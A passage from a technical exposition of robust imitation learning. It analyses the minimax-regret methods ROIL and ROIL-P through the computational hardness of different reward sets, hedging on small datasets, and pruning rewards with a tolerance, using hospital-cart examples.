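Suppose the cart can go left or right at a first junction. The left-hand route leads to a second junction with three exits: one passes one person, one crosses one metre of carpet and one has one heavy door. The right-hand route involves half a unit of each feature. Ignore discounting, and suppose the only demonstration shows the porter going left at the first junction. The consistent experts then differ only in their choice among the three exits. ROIL sends the cart left and makes it use each exit a third of the time. Its worst-case regret is 2/3, which occurs when the true reward is 1 for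 a feature that the expert always collects. If the cart were allowed to go right despite the demonstration, its worst-case regret would be only 1/2.

Before the demonstration, ROIL would have gone right itself, with the same worst-case regret of 1/2. An extra demonstration can raise t* because it restricts the learner as well as the imagined experts. The guarantee of recovering the expert's exact policy depends on this restriction on the learner. Without it, full coverage would still reduce the regret to zero, but the learner might choose a different policy with the same feature totals.

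The geometry also shows that ROIL's answer may not be unique. If one feature total ranges from 0 to 10 and another, which the learner can control separately, from 0 to 2, then t* is 5. The learner can place the second total anywhere in its range without affecting the worst case, so ROIL ranks those policies equally. The result also depends on units, so anyone using ROIL has to choose the scale of each feature carefully. Measuring carpet in centimetres instead of metres makes its range a hundred times wider, and the learner may then hedge almost entirely about carpet.

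### Why other reward sets can be intractable

ROIL's program stays small because its reward set has few corners. If each weight could independently take any value between −1 and 1, the set would have 2ᵏ corners, and twenty features would require more than a million decision processes instead of 40. Limiting the sum of the squared weights, as Abbeel and Ng did, gives a round set, and any point on its surface could be the worst case.

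Occupancy matching is manageable under all of these limits, because its target û is a fixed point and minimising the distance to a fixed point is a convex problem. ROIL must first find the farthest consistent expert, which means maximising a distance over a polytope. Knauer, König and Werner (2013), in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization*, summarise how hard this is when linear inequalities describe the polytope. Linear programming handles the L∞ norm efficiently. The problem is NP-hard for the Euclidean norm (which corresponds to the limit on squared weights) and the L1 norm (which corresponds to separate limits on each weight), so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

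This hardness carries over to very simple decision processes. Suppose a run starts at random in one of several undemonstrated states, each offering two actions with exactly opposite features, and ends after one action. The feature totals of all the consistent policies form a slanted box centred on zero. Tossing a fair coin in every state puts the learner at the centre, and t* is the distance from the centre to the farthest corner. Knauer and colleagues cite an earlier proof that finding this distance is NP-hard in both the Euclidean and the L1 norm.

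Doko and colleagues call their choice of limit on the weights "crucial" for tractability, but any reward set with few corners would do. Syed and Schapire's non-negative weights that sum to 1, for example, have only k corners. Separate limits on each weight also work when there are few features, since five features give only 32 corners. Knauer and colleagues prove that the Euclidean case stays hard in a stronger sense even in low dimensions, though approximate answers are still feasible to compute there. Xia, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Chebyshev Center of the Intersection of Balls*, prove that finding a Euclidean Chebyshev centre is NP-hard for another kind of set, the region where several balls overlap.

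Arbitrary linear constraints on the rewards create a further difficulty, because they make it hard even to check a given policy. Xu and Shie Mannor proved that, under such constraints, it is NP-complete to decide whether a policy's worst-case regret against the best policy reaches 1.

The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some list of n zeros and ones satisfies a given set of inequalities, which is known to be hard. One action earns −1 for certain, and another leads at random to one of n states. Each of these states offers two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 0 and always sum to −1. The better action earns 0 only if one reward is 0 and the other is −1. The certain action therefore has a regret of 1 only if the rewards take these extreme values in all n states. The inequalities restrict which combinations of rewards the reward set allows, so deciding whether the regret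 reaches 1 would also solve the original problem.

Xu also identified easy cases. If the reward set has few corners, one can solve a decision process for each corner and then a single linear program. ROIL uses the same method but considers only consistent policies. Another easy case is when only a few deterministic policies are worth considering because other policies beat the rest under every allowed reward.

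For general reward sets, Regan and Boutilier add the constraints gradually. They keep a list of threats, each consisting of a reward and its best policy, and a linear program finds the learner's best policy against the list. A second program then searches for the threat that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret exceeds the value found by the first program, they add the threat to the list and repeat the process. Few rounds were usually enough, but each search took a lot of computation because it needed a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. Letting those variables take fractional values reduced the computation, but the procedure may then stop before reaching the solution and report too low a worst-case regret.

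### What ROIL assumes

ROIL needs the correct transition probabilities. If the learner estimates them from data, errors change both the set of valid occupancy frequencies and every b(w), so t* no longer bounds the true regret. Hedging over the dynamics as well would be much harder. A linear program can find the minimax-regret policy for a short list of possible rewards under one set of dynamics, but *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard for a list of decision processes whose dynamics differ. The proof builds one decision process for each clause of a logical formula and lets the policy's action in each state set one variable to true or false. A policy with zero regret in every process exists only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

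The problem is still NP-hard when the transition probabilities of each state-action pair vary independently, as *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, study the case where rewards and transitions are both uncertain and vary independently across pairs. They prove that even finding a model under which a given policy's regret exceeds a stated limit is NP-hard.

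The sets of states and actions must be finite, because the program has a variable for each state-action pair. Doko and colleagues leave continuous states and non-linear rewards to future work. The true reward must also be a weighted sum of the chosen features, with weights within the limit. If the expert cares about something the features omit, the learner's loss can exceed t*.

The basic method also assumes a deterministic expert. If the porter takes the corridor on one visit to a junction and the waiting room on the next, the set of consistent policies is empty, because no policy can always take both actions. Any mixture of the two actions would satisfy the equation behind Υ. If the data contain only one visit to the junction, the error is less obvious. ROIL would keep only policies that always take the recorded route, which would exclude the porter's true policy.

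For experts who randomise, Doko and colleagues propose estimating the expert's action probabilities, π̂(a|s), in each demonstrated state and requiring a consistent policy to come within ε of them. They note that this constraint is convex. It is in fact linear once we multiply through by the visits to the state:

(π̂(a|s) − ε) Σ_b u(s,b) ≤ u(s,a) ≤ (π̂(a|s) + ε) Σ_b u(s,b)

The argument about corners still applies, so the learner solves 2k linear programs for the values b(w) and then one more for the policy.

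Choosing ε is difficult. Suppose the porter took the corridor on seven of ten visits to a junction. With ε = 0.1, ROIL would include porters who take it between 60% and 80% of the time. But a porter who takes it only half the time would still take it seven or more times in ten visits with a probability of about 17%. A larger ε is more likely to include the real expert, but it rules out fewer other possible experts. Even with full coverage, a range of possible experts remains, so the worst-case regret usually stays above zero.

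## Why the worst-case policy is too cautious on small datasets

On a small dataset, ROIL may earn no more than a policy that acts at random. Doko and colleagues show this with the two-exit problem in which LPAL inferred the right exit from the state frequencies. Action a1 leads permanently to the plus state, which is worth 1 per step, and a2 leads permanently to the minus state, which is worth −1 per step. The expert takes a1, but the dataset contains only examples from the plus state.

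### A choice that no example covers

The problem has a single feature, which is 1 in the plus state, −1 in the minus state and 0 at the start. The weight w can therefore lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and ROIL has to check only the two corners, w = −1 and w = 1. The true reward has w = 1. Setting w = −1 makes the minus state the desirable one.

With γ = 0.9, a run makes 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to whichever state it enters. If the learner takes a1 with probability x, its return is 18x − 9 when w = 1 and 9 − 18x when w = −1. The best consistent expert earns 9 in both cases, so the learner's regrets are

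18(1 − x) when w = 1
18x when w = −1

The two are equal at x = 1/2, where both are 9. ROIL therefore takes each action half the time, and its expected return under the true reward is 0, compared with 9 for the expert.

The two regrets add up to 18 for every x, so the larger one is never below 9, and no other solver could improve on the coin toss. A learner that always took a1 would match the expert under the true reward, but its worst-case regret would be 18. The coin toss is the correct solution to ROIL's optimisation problem, so the excess caution comes from the set of candidates.

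Adding more copies of the same demonstration changes nothing, because ROIL ignores how often a pair appears. The worst-case regret would be 9 even with no data, because both actions in the plus state have the same effect. The demonstrations therefore contribute nothing to ROIL's guarantee of 9, although this is still below the largest possible regret of 18. Doko and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that ROIL cannot give any guarantee on the regret here.

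### Where the caution comes from

Several properties of the method together produce the coin toss, and in this example changing any one of them would remove it.

Most obviously, the dataset has no example from the start state. With one such example, every consistent policy would take a1 there, and the worst-case regret would fall to 0. An example from the minus state would not help, because the action there makes no difference.

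The reward set also contains the opposite of every reward. Whatever a policy gains under w by raising a feature total, it loses under −w, so a learner facing both has to stay in the middle. Suppose instead that the designer could limit the weight to between −c and 1, with c below 1. The regrets become 18(1 − x) and 18cx, and the best x is 1/(1 + c):

| Lowest allowed weight | Probability of a1 | Worst-case regret | Return under the true reward |
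|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 9 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The last row corresponds to Syed and Schapire's non-negative weights. Doko and colleagues don't require the designer to know in advance that the feature is good, so their policy has to hedge.

The adversary's freedom to choose the expert and the reward together matters as well. There are four ways to combine the two exits with the two extreme weights:

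| Imagined expert takes | Weight | Expert's return | ROIL's return | Regret against this expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| a1 | −1 | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| a2 | 1 | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| a2 | −1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If separate coin flips determined the expert and the weight, ROIL's average regret would be 0. The adversary instead matches each weight with the expert who does best under it. If the learner knew that the expert's exit was a1, only the first two rows would remain, and it would take a1 with no risk of doing worse than the expert.

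With more states, this matching produces some strange imagined experts. Suppose the hospital cart reaches a junction with no demonstration, where one route is crowded and carpeted and the other is empty and bare. The porter took the empty, bare route at two other junctions with the same trade-off. If the choice at one junction does not affect which junctions come next, ROIL takes each route half the time at the new one. It hedges against a porter who likes crowds, yet avoids them wherever there is a demonstration and seeks them out here. The result would be the same with two hundred demonstrations at other junctions, or if the porter had taken the crowded route every time.

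Basic ROIL thus cannot carry a preference from one state to another, which is the usual advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over cloning. Because ROIL does not assume that the porter's actions served the porter's aims, a demonstration affects other states only by changing where consistent policies can go.

Finally, ROIL ignores how likely each candidate is. Suppose a designer is 99% sure that w = 1 and thinks the only alternative is w = −1. Always taking a1 would then have an expected regret of 0.18, compared with 9 for the coin toss. ROIL has no input for the designer's confidence, so its policy would be the same if the designer were 99.99% sure.

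Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, gives avoiding prior probabilities as one motive for using minimax regret. But his method of proof shows that the rule is not neutral. He treats the problem as a game against Nature, which picks the true state of the world at random so as to make the decision maker's regret large. In the two-exit problem, Nature would choose w = 1 and w = −1 with equal probability, and every policy would then have an expected regret of 9. ROIL therefore chooses a policy that would suit a learner who thought the two weights equally likely, even if there is good evidence for one of them.

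### Coverage and sample count

Suppose there are ten start states instead of one, each equally likely and each with its own pair of exits to the plus and minus states. The expert always heads for the plus state. Each start state without a demonstration then contributes 0.9 to the worst-case regret, and ROIL earns nothing on average from runs that begin there. If the examples come from start states drawn uniformly at random, each start state is still missing after m examples with probability 0.9ᵐ. This gives the following results, with averages for the random datasets:

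| Dataset | Start states covered | Worst-case regret | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1,000 examples from one start state | 1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 examples from random start states | 6.5 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 20 examples from random start states | 8.8 | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| One example from each start state | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state, so only examples from new states make the worst-case policy less cautious. Repeated examples from a state do help if the expert randomises, because the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action.

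Some new states matter more than others, however. Leaving out a start state that occurs once in a thousand runs would add only 0.009 to the worst-case regret. A state's importance can also be much greater than its share of visits. In the original two-exit problem, the start accounts for only one of the expert's ten discounted visits, but the action taken there determines where the other nine take place.

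Proposition 4 requires a demonstration in every state, but covering every state that the expert can reach is enough. A policy that agrees with the expert in all those states never reaches any others, so it has the same occupancy frequency as the expert. The two conditions are the same under Doko and colleagues' assumption that a run can start in any state. That assumption doesn't hold in the two-exit problem, where every run starts in the same state. A recording of the expert's first two steps there would cover both the start state and the plus state, making it more useful than any number of examples from the plus state alone.

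Each new demonstrated state can shrink the set of imagined experts but never enlarge it. The policy doesn't necessarily become less cautious, though. As the example with three exits showed, a demonstration also restricts the learner and can raise the smallest achievable worst-case regret, t*.

Kim and colleagues reach a related conclusion about rewards. They assume that each demonstrator comes with a stated limit on how far the behaviour falls short of optimal, and they keep only the rewards that respect every limit. Repeating a demonstrator with the same behaviour and the same limit adds a constraint that is already there. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

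ε′ < α / |Z|

where ε′ is the new demonstrator's stated limit, α is the share of discounted visits to state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and |Z| is the number of pairs already visited. If a tenth of the visits are to new pairs and the earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs, the limit has to be below 0.005. This is less demanding than it looks, because the rewards in their framework are non-negative and sum to 1 over all pairs, so the average reward is only 1 divided by the total number of pairs. The condition is also only sufficient, so a demonstrator who fails it may still narrow the set.

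They also prove that a group of mediocre demonstrators can replace a near-optimal one, given a limit on how bad each demonstrator may be. Every reward under which the truly optimal policy would do badly must conflict with at least one of these limits, and the limits must be close to the demonstrators' real shortfalls. The result supports variety over repetition among demonstrators, but it does not apply to basic ROIL, which sets no limit on how bad the expert may be.

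### The worst-case value as a diagnostic

When ROIL hedges, the value of t* at least shows the problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) generalise this idea in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In their framework, feedback restricts the reward to a feasible set, and an application assigns a loss to each possible output, such as a policy, a prediction or a reward function, under each reward. They choose the output whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest, and call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application. The same data can therefore be good enough for one application and useless for another.

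One of their applications is planning under a cost limit, where the benchmark is the best policy within the limit. Basic ROIL has this form, except that their runs have a fixed length. Its cost is the discounted number of visits to actions that contradict a demonstration, and its limit is zero. The demonstrations therefore restrict the policies but provide no feedback about the reward, and t* is the uninformativeness of the resulting problem.

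A large value means that no output can have a good worst-case guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker kind of guarantee. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much regret this might cause. In the two-exit problem, such a method would commit to one exit without reporting that its worst-case regret is 18.

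Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies the framework to the narrower question of how much better one given policy is than another under the unknown reward. The feedback can include demonstrations by experts with a stated limit on their shortfall, and comparisons between recorded runs or between policies. Rob-ReL finds the largest and smallest differences in return that any feasible reward allows. Its answer is the midpoint of these two values, and the uninformativeness is half the gap between them. Both searches are convex problems because the difference in return is linear in the reward and every piece of feedback is a convex constraint.

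Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, Rob-ReL comes within ε of the best worst-case guarantee. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs at most on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) recorded runs of each policy, for S states, A actions and H steps per run. The proof requires some reward to satisfy all the constraints with a margin of ξ.

In a demonstration of Rob-ReL, a fictional user called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible rewards allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. This range includes zero, so the feedback does not establish which policy she prefers. Rob-ReL estimates the difference as 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by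 1.64.

The true difference is 0.39, so Rob-ReL's actual error is only 0.19. Uninformativeness is an upper bound on the loss and can be far above the actual loss. Likewise, a large t* shows that the data cannot support a strong guarantee, but the policy may still do well. t* also depends on the limit on the weights and the units of the features. Comparing it with its value for an empty dataset removes the effect of overall scale. In the two-exit problem both values are 9, so the examples have not lowered t*.

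The worst-case value can also guide data collection. Regan and Boutilier used the minimax-regret solution to choose which questions to ask a user, such as whether the reward for some state-action pair is at least b. With ROIL, a designer could compute t* for every answer the expert might give in each uncovered state. In the two-exit problem, one example from the start would lower t* from 9 to 0 whichever action the expert took, while another example from the plus state would instead leave t* at 9.

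### No-data rules in statistics

Minimax regret can also make statisticians disregard their data, although it does use data that bear on the decision. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, studies a planner who uses minimax regret to choose between two treatments after a small trial. If all patients belong to one group, each treatment either succeeds or fails, and the trial gives each treatment to half the patients, the planner picks the treatment with more successes and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

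The result changes when patients differ in some recorded characteristic and the planner assumes nothing about how its values are related. The minimax-regret rule for each group then uses only that group's data. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, explains the most extreme case, where the characteristic varies continuously, such as exactly measured body weight. No patient in the trial weighs exactly the same as the next patient to arrive, so the planner has no relevant data and assigns the treatment with probability 1/2, even if every treated patient in the trial recovered and every untreated patient did not. Stoye calls such a rule a "no-data rule".

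For the cart at a new junction, as for the next patient, a worst-case rule ignores evidence from similar situations because no assumption connects them to the new one. Opocher reports that a later paper by Stoye adds such an assumption by limiting how much expected outcomes can differ between groups. If the limit is tight enough, the best rule pools the groups' data.

Stoye's 2007 paper gives a closer parallel to repeated examples from the plus state. In it, a trial can reach only a share p of the population, and the remaining patients may respond differently. If outcomes range from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret cannot fall below (1 − p)/2. It reaches this floor at a finite sample size, and adding more patients does not lower it further. If 10% of the population is out of reach, Stoye's formula gives a floor of 0.05, which the planner reaches after about 127 patients. If at least half is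 out of reach, the worst-case regret is the same for every sample size. If the planner cannot rule out that the trial represents nobody beyond its own participants, a coin toss is optimal whatever the results.

Worst-case regret can even fail to distinguish between rules. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) studies a planner who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. In some of the settings it covers, every treatment rule minimises worst-case regret, including rules that ignore the trial data.

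Critics of minimax methods often object that the worst cases are implausible. Opocher agrees that this is true in many applications and calls it "the cost of being as general as possible" about the state of the world while also choosing a rule before seeing the data. The second part doesn't apply to ROIL, which computes its policy after seeing the demonstrations. Its worst cases are implausible because its candidate set is so general.

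### When hedging is justified

Caution is easiest to defend when a wrong guess loses far more than a right one gains. Suppose a shortcut raises the cart's return by 1 if the porter avoided it merely out of habit, but lowers it by 100 if the porter was keeping carts out of a sterile area. The minimax-regret policy takes the shortcut with probability 1/101, and its largest regret is just under 1. Always taking the shortcut has a higher expected return than this policy only if the probability that the porter was protecting a sterile area is below 1/101. A designer who cannot justify such a low probability has good reason to let the cart avoid the shortcut nearly every time.

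In the two-exit problem the stakes are equal, so the argument is much weaker. Taking a1 has the higher expected return whenever w = 1 is more likely than w = −1. If the demonstrations are on-policy, the expert's presence in the plus state is evidence for w = 1, and pruning can use that evidence. Averaging over the candidates could use it too, but someone would have to supply the candidates' probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst case in their framework because the learner knows only that the reward lies in the feasible set.

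The coin toss is also a poor form of caution if the cart makes only one run. ROIL's expected regret is 9 under either weight, but in a single run the cart goes to one state or the other and loses either nothing or 18. If there were a third exit to a neutral state worth 0 per step, always taking it would also have an expected regret of 9 under either weight, but the loss would be 9 in every run. A hospital would probably prefer that policy, but ROIL ranks the two equally because it compares only expected returns.

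Whether ROIL is too cautious therefore depends on what the designer knows about the expert. If the porter might be a trainee who chooses routes at random, two hundred trips down the empty corridor are no evidence about people or carpets, so a reward that favours crowds should remain a candidate. But if the designer knows the porter is good at the job, that reward is hard to reconcile with the demonstrations, and ROIL is guarding against a possibility the designer could already rule out.

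## Pruning rewards under which the expert would look poor

Basic ROIL allows for an expert of any quality, so even after two hundred trips down the empty corridor, it cannot rule out that the porter likes crowds. ROIL-P also assumes that the expert is close to optimal. If the demonstrated behaviour would be a poor choice under some reward, that reward is then unlikely to be the true one, so the learner discards it and minimises worst-case regret over the rest.

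Doko and colleagues keep a weight vector w if the expert's estimated return under it, plus a tolerance τ ≥ 0, reaches the best return that any policy can achieve:

û·Φw + τ ≥ max over u of u·Φw

Here u ranges over all valid occupancy frequencies, including those of policies that contradict the demonstrations. The shortfall of w is the expert's estimated regret, which is the best return under w minus the expert's estimated return. ROIL-P keeps w if its shortfall is at most τ.

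Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, study the same quantity with the expert's true return in place of the estimate. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) had introduced it for optimal experts. In one of their examples, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. The muffin isn't optimal under either, so the strict feasible reward set excludes both. The expert's shortfall is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second, so a small tolerance keeps the first and discards the second.

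With no tolerance, a single slip by the expert can rule out every reward that favours one policy over another. In one proof, Lazzati and colleagues use a construction with many separate one-step decisions. In each, action a1 gives a reward of θ, an unknown number between −1 and 1, and a2 gives 0. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely decisions and the expert takes a1 in all but one. Only θ = 0 makes this behaviour optimal, and under that reward every policy is equally good. With a tolerance of τ = 0.001, every positive θ remains a candidate, but negative values remain only down to about −0.001.

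Pruning lets ROIL apply a preference shown in one state to another, which basic ROIL cannot do. Suppose the hospital cart starts at one of three junctions with equal probability, and the run ends after a single choice. At two of them, the porter takes an empty, bare route over a crowded, carpeted one. The porter's estimated totals for people and carpet are both 0, so with τ = 0 a weight vector survives only if no policy earns more than 0 under it. If the third junction offers the same two routes, no surviving vector gives the crowded, carpeted one a higher reward. The cart then always takes the empty, bare route, whereas basic ROIL would choose either route with equal probability.

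If the third junction instead offers a crowded hall with a bare floor and an empty hall with a carpet, the cart still takes each hall half the time. The demonstrations would be optimal both for a porter who only avoids people and for one who only avoids carpet, so pruning keeps both explanations.

### From sampled weights to a policy

ROIL-P works in five steps:

1. Estimate û from the demonstrations with the discounted count.
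2. Draw m weight vectors uniformly from the allowed set, in which the absolute weights sum to at most 1.
3. For each vector, solve the decision process to find the best return, then subtract the expert's estimated return to get the shortfall.
4. Set τ so that 10% of the vectors have a shortfall of at most τ, and discard the other 90%.
5. For each survivor, compute b(w), the best return of a consistent policy, and solve ROIL's linear program with one regret constraint per survivor.

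According to the published description, the samples come from the pruned set. This can't be literally right, because the pruned set depends on τ, which the learner chooses after sampling. The learner can easily sample uniformly from the allowed set. With k features, it draws k + 1 numbers from an exponential distribution, divides each by their sum, drops the last one and gives the others random signs.

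If m is 1,000, the learner solves 1,000 ordinary decision processes and 100 restricted ones, which allow only the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state. Basic ROIL with ten features needs to solve only 20 restricted ones. The final program is still small because each reward that survives pruning adds one constraint.

The program also protects against weight vectors that the learner never drew. Regret is convex in w, so the policy's regret under an average of several vectors kept after pruning is at most its regret under the worst of them. The shortfall is also convex in w, so every such average belongs to the pruned set.

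After the draw, the problem is what *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* calls an uncertain MDP, which is a finite list of decision processes with the same states and actions. Here the processes differ only in their rewards, so a linear program is enough. ROIL-P also allows randomised policies, whereas that paper considers only deterministic ones. ROIL-P measures regret against the best consistent policy, while the paper measures it against the best policy for each process.

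### Why ROIL-P samples instead of checking corners

Before pruning, the allowed set has only 2k corners, and basic ROIL checks them all. Pruning cuts this set, adding a flat face for each policy that could beat the expert by more than τ. With four actions and 1,600 states, there are 4¹⁶⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and any of them might contribute a face. The worst surviving reward is still at a corner of the pruned set, but there may be far too many corners to list. Regan and Boutilier rule out listing corners for the same reason in their problem, where constraints on the reward can come from users' answers or observed behaviour.

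Listing policies is no easier. A learner could consider only policies that are optimal under at least one candidate reward, but *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that there can also be very many of these and that enumerating them remains difficult.

Checking a single weight vector is much easier. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines the same set of rewards, with a tolerance ε, and tests a vector by solving one decision process. If the best policy for that vector beats the expert by more than ε, the vector is excluded. That policy also gives a linear inequality that the excluded vector violates and every surviving vector satisfies. The ellipsoid method, a classical optimisation algorithm, can use such inequalities one at a time to optimise a linear function over the set in polynomial time. Huang and colleagues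 use it to find their policy exactly, without sampling. They also give a faster iterative method, whose error after T rounds is of order 1/√T.

This approach works because it uses the maximin rule. For a fixed policy, the adversary minimises the policy's return, which is linear in w. In ROIL-P, the adversary instead maximises the policy's regret against the best consistent policy. This regret is convex in w, and maximising a convex function over a polytope is hard in general. Xu and Mannor's NP-completeness result covers arbitrary linear constraints on the reward, so the problem may be easier under the particular constraints that pruning creates. Sampling avoids the exact maximisation but gives only an approximate answer.

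### The two-exit problem with pruning

The two-exit problem, in which basic ROIL chooses each exit with equal probability, shows the effect of the tolerance. The figures below follow from Doko and colleagues' definition of the pruned set but do not appear in their paper.

As before, a1 leads from the start to the plus state, a2 leads to the minus state, γ is 0.9 and all the examples come from the plus state. The estimate û assigns all ten discounted visits to that state, so the expert's estimated return is 10w. The best policy makes nine visits to whichever state w favours, for a return of 9|w|. Every positive weight survives, because 10w is more than 9w. A negative weight survives if

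10w + τ ≥ −9w

which means w ≥ −τ/19. The surviving weights therefore run from −τ/19 to 1. This has the same effect as a designer's limit of −c on the weight, with c = τ/19, so the learner again takes a1 with probability 1/(1 + c). Its regret against the best policy is then 18c/(1 + c) if the true weight is 1, and 18/(1 + c) if the true weight is −1:

| Tolerance τ | Lowest surviving weight | Probability of a1 | Regret if the true weight is 1 | Regret if the true weight is −1 |
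|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 9.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 12 |
| 19 | −1 | 0.50 | 9 | 9 |

The two regrets add up to 18 in every row, so lowering τ only moves regret from one case to the other. At τ = 19 pruning removes nothing, and the policy is the same coin toss as in basic ROIL.

If the demonstrations are on-policy, pruning works as intended. The expert is in the plus state because it took a1, and a near-optimal expert takes a1 only if the true weight is positive or very close to 0. With τ = 0, ROIL-P matches the expert's return of 9, whereas basic ROIL's return is 0.

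But suppose a teacher picked the plus state for the demonstration, and the true weight is −1. The dataset is the same. Any τ below 19 removes the true reward, and at τ = 0 the learner always takes a1, which doubles its regret from 9 to 18. The linear program's output doesn't show this increase, because it reports the largest regret among the surviving rewards, which is 0 at τ = 0, whereas basic ROIL would have reported 9.

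A designer who assigns probabilities to the two weights would never need an intermediate tolerance in this problem. Expected regret is lowest at τ = 0 if w = 1 is the more likely weight, and at τ = 19, which allows the most hedging, if w = −1 is. Intermediate tolerances make sense only for someone who accepts higher expected regret for some protection against the less likely case.

### A tolerance that keeps the true reward

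Pruning keeps the true reward if τ is at least ξ + e. Here ξ is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under the true reward, and e is the largest error in the expert's estimated feature totals, as in LPAL's bound. The absolute weights sum to at most 1, so using û instead of the expert's true occupancy changes the expert's return by at most e. The expert's estimated shortfall under the true reward is therefore at most ξ + e.

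The same reasoning limits how cautious ROIL-P can be. Under every surviving reward, the expert's policy is within τ + e of the best policy. That policy is also consistent with the data, so the policy that minimises worst-case regret has a worst-case regret of at most τ + e. If the designer sets τ to ξ + e, the learner loses at most ξ + 2e against the expert under the true reward. For an optimal expert this is 2e, the same as LPAL's bound. The loss also can't exceed basic ROIL's t*, because pruning only removes candidates. These bounds apply to the full pruned set, not to a random sample from it.

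In the two-exit problem with on-policy data, the expert's true feature total is 9 and the estimate is 10, so e is 1. With an optimal expert and τ = 1, ROIL-P takes a1 95% of the time and has a worst-case regret of 0.9 instead of 9. If a teacher instead chose the plus state and the expert would have gone to the minus state, the expert's true total is −9 and e is 19, so the only safe tolerance is 19, which prunes nothing.

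Other researchers treat the tolerance as an assumption about the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) assumes the designer knows an upper bound on how far an expert falls short of optimal performance. Huang and colleagues likewise fix ε in advance, at 0.5 in their grid worlds.

Lazzati and colleagues add an allowance for estimation error. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated shortfall is within ε of the true one, and that the designer wants to keep the rewards whose true shortfall is at most Δ. A cut-off of Δ + ε on the estimated shortfall keeps all of them and admits no reward whose true shortfall exceeds Δ + 2ε. A cut-off of Δ − ε admits only rewards whose true shortfall is at most Δ, but may drop some of them. The higher cut-off is the right one when the main concern is to avoid deleting the true reward.

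The number of recorded runs this requires grows only logarithmically with the number of rewards tested, but it can still be large. Suppose returns lie between −10 and 10, the learner knows the transition probabilities, and it has drawn 1,000 weight vectors. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,100 complete runs by the expert are enough to estimate every shortfall to within 1 with 95% confidence, and about 85 are enough to estimate them to within 5. Such bounds are pessimistic, as Abbeel and Ng's experiments showed, but the tolerance still has to be large to safely keep the true reward when the dataset is small, which is also when basic ROIL would benefit most from pruning.

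The shortfall also depends on the dynamics, because the best policy may use actions that the expert never took. Lazzati and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert always takes a1, while a2 might lead either to the same place or to a better one. The expert's shortfall is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and no amount of expert data can distinguish the two. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the smallest and largest shortfalls that the data allow. A cautious version of ROIL-P would discard a reward only if its smallest possible shortfall exceeded τ.

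### Bringing back the estimate that ROIL avoided

ROIL's main attraction is that it works without û, which off-policy data distort. On their conference poster, Doko and colleagues describe reliance on û as the weakness of earlier methods, and they list the freedom to choose how much to rely on it as one of ROIL's contributions. ROIL-P does rely on û, so it can have the same weakness. In their paper, they defend the pruning test by pointing out that whether a policy is optimal doesn't depend on the starting distribution.

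When a run can start anywhere, an optimal policy is optimal from every state, so changing where runs start can't make it suboptimal. The pruning test, however, compares two returns: the best return for runs that start as the task specifies, and û, which reflects whatever states the dataset contains.

The two-place hospital shows the consequence. With one example from each place, û is 5 for both, although the porter, who always heads for the storeroom, has a true occupancy of 0.5 in the ward and 9.5 in the storeroom:

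| Reward | Expert's true shortfall | Shortfall estimated from û |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in the storeroom | 0 | 4.5 |
| −1 per step in the ward | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 per step in the ward | 9 | 4.5 |
| −1 per step in the storeroom | 9 | 4.5 |

The porter's policy is the best possible under two of these rewards and the worst possible under the other two. Yet the test gives all four the same score, so no tolerance can separate them. The mistake does no harm here, because both places have a demonstration and only one policy is consistent with the data. In a building with undemonstrated rooms, the same mistake would affect which rewards the learner hedges against.

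One way to account for Doko and colleagues' point is to compute the best return for runs that start where the data start. In the two-exit problem, examples from the plus state amount to runs that start there. Every policy then earns 10w, so the shortfall is 0 under every weight and nothing is pruned. This fair comparison removes the risk of deleting the true reward, but in this example it also removes all the benefit of pruning.

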